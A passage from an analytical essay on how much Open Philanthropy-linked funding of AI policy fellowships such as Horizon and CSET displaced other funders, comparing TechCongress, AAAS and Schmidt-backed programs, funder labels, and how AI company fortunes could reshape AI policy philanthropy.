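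TechCongress says that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget, while Good Ventures supplied about 39% of Horizon's $30.1 million. If Horizon had followed the same 20% limit and its other donors had given the same amounts, it could have raised at most about $23 million, roughly a quarter less. The shortfall would have been smaller if Good Ventures was crowding those donors out, because they would have given more once it gave less.

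No foundation seems to have said publicly that it canceled a planned AI policy program because Open Philanthropy already had one, which would be the most direct proof that Open Philanthropy displaced other funders. It may even have prompted some rivals to enter the field, since Politico described critics building their own network in Washington as a counterweight. Raji thought the critics were badly outgunned, but that doesn't show that they lost a donor because of Open Philanthropy.

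### How much a head start is worth

Suppose a program places 20 fellows a year for ten years, and each serves for one year. The program supplies 200 fellow-years. If another funder would otherwise have started a program with equally good fellows working on the same subjects, the gain is only the fellow-years that the other funder would not have supplied.

| Without the program | Fellow-years from the substitute | Fellow-years gained |
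|---|---:|---:|
| A full substitute starts after two years | 160 | 40 |
| A full substitute starts after four years | 120 | 80 |
| A full substitute starts after six years | 80 | 120 |
| A substitute half the size starts at once | 100 | 100 |
| A substitute half the size starts after four years | 60 | 140 |

If another funder would have started a similar program later, the original program's added contribution stops growing once the substitute reaches full size. If the substitute would have stayed too small or worked on other subjects, the original program fills a gap every year. For example, a funder that paid for 20 technology fellows, only ten of whom worked on frontier AI, would count as half a substitute for this purpose.

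The answer differs for CSET and Horizon. CSET started nearly three years before the closest alternative, Schmidt's project, which had a somewhat different aim. Horizon began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and AAAS had its AI fellows in Congress by the end of 2023. Horizon's advantage was therefore more in size and subject than in timing. AAAS started with six AI fellows, while Horizon planned to place 35 people in 2026, though some of Horizon's people work on biotechnology.

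Among newer programs, TechCongress now offers an AI Safety Fellowship with a stipend of $190,000 a year, while R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* describes a six-week course that teaches congressional staff about AI "through a market-oriented lens". The course could help a busy aide, but it doesn't add another specialist to the office.

Counting fellow-years gives every year of work equal weight, which Moore thinks is badly wrong. He told Siegel Family Endowment, which funds TechCongress, that a fellow's output roughly triples with each additional year in Congress. At that rate, a fellow who produces one unit in the first year produces 27 in the fourth and 40 over all four years. His estimate is an impression and probably too high, but new congressional staff do have a great deal to learn.

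By early 2026 TechCongress had placed more than 130 fellows, and 35 of them, about one in four, had become congressional staff (TechCongress, 2026). Suppose that five fellows in a group of 20 stay for four years and the other 15 leave after one year. On Moore's figures, the five who stay would produce 200 units and the 15 who leave would produce 15.

Now suppose the substitute could take only ten of the 20. If it took all five who would stay, the loss would be ten units out of 215, or about 5%. If it took none of them, the loss would be 205 units, or about 95%. So the number of places matters much less than whether the most committed people would have found another way into government. Some probably would have, since TechCongress and AAAS were open to them and people determined to work there are likely to apply to more than one program. Horizon could check this by asking former fellows which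 other offers they had and following the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected.

### What label the substitute would have carried

If Schmidt had paid for Washington's AI specialists, they would have had a label too. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, criticized Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic initiative, for indirectly paying the salary of the chief of staff at the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that Rachel Wallace, the office's general counsel at the time, filed a whistleblower complaint about possible conflicts of interest. It also counts at least 24 fellows in government posts through a Federation of American Scientists program that Schmidt largely supported.

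Schmidt Futures said it had supported the science office's staff through the federation's "talent hub". Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wanted more than that explanation and asked the White House for records on the federation's fellows, who were working under the same personnel law that other private programs use. The complaint about Schmidt closely resembles the one about Horizon, since both object to a billionaire using an intermediary to pay the salaries of people who advise on his interests. The Schmidt complaint is more serious in one respect, because his critics were concerned about his private investments, while Moskovitz had pledged his Anthropic profits to philanthropy.

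Money from AI companies would have been even harder to defend. Stretton's complaint about the AI industry's staffers in Congress fits the AAAS group much better than it fits Horizon, because AI companies paid for part of the AAAS program.

The general foundations would have brought a political label. *TechCongress Foundation*, a conservative profile from InfluenceWatch, describes as left-of-center both Ford and New America, the think tank that first housed TechCongress. It also objects to the program's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Under Trump, being described as left-of-center could have done as much harm as a link to effective altruism. So far the description doesn't seem to have kept Republicans away. TechCongress places equal numbers of fellows with each party, and one of its 2025 fellows now advises the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls.

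TechCongress is therefore the best evidence that a fellowship can have a milder label, although its broad subject matter must help. Someone looking for "doomers" is unlikely to target a fellow who works on data privacy or government websites. If TechCongress had been devoted to AI catastrophe, it would have attracted more suspicion, even with the same donors.

The cost of effective altruism's label is therefore smaller than it would be if the alternative were money with no label. In the invented example, the specialists lost two meetings because of the label. If they would have lost one by taking Schmidt's money, then taking effective altruism money instead lost them only one more. But this subtraction applies only to specialists whom Schmidt would have paid. For the others, the alternative was to have neither the expert nor the label.

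### What AI fortunes would change

Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to go public before the end of 2026, and their shareholders could give far more than Moskovitz and Tuna, on whom earlier funding had depended. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the two offerings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give away about $37 billion. Berger put annual giving at roughly $40 billion, which is four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than 10% of American philanthropy.

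This projection depends on share prices that nobody yet knows, and most of the money would go to causes other than AI policy. But if only 1% went to AI policy, that would be about $370 million a year, two and a half times the known grants to Washington's AI policy groups from 2019 to 2025. Money arriving in 2027 could not have replaced CSET's first grant in 2019. It also wouldn't show that outsiders would have stepped in, because many of the new donors work at companies whose founders have long worried about the same risks.

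Who decides where the money goes will determine how much grantees still depend on a single funder. The OpenAI Foundation has made "AI resilience" one of its main areas, so a think tank that Coefficient Giving rejects may have another large funder to approach. The two funders are not entirely separate, because the foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on preventing and treating disease. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much money would come to him from Anthropic's donors. If most of them give through Coefficient Giving, its grantees will depend less on one fortune, but they will still depend just as much on Coefficient Giving's judgment.

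They will also depend more on the AI industry. A group that wanted stricter rules for Anthropic alone could apply to the OpenAI Foundation, and one that criticized OpenAI could ask Anthropic's shareholders. A group that wanted costly rules for both would have to ask people who stood to lose money from those rules. Some donors would give anyway, as Moskovitz did while he held Anthropic shares. But $500,000 from Ford or Hewlett could become more valuable to that group than it is now.
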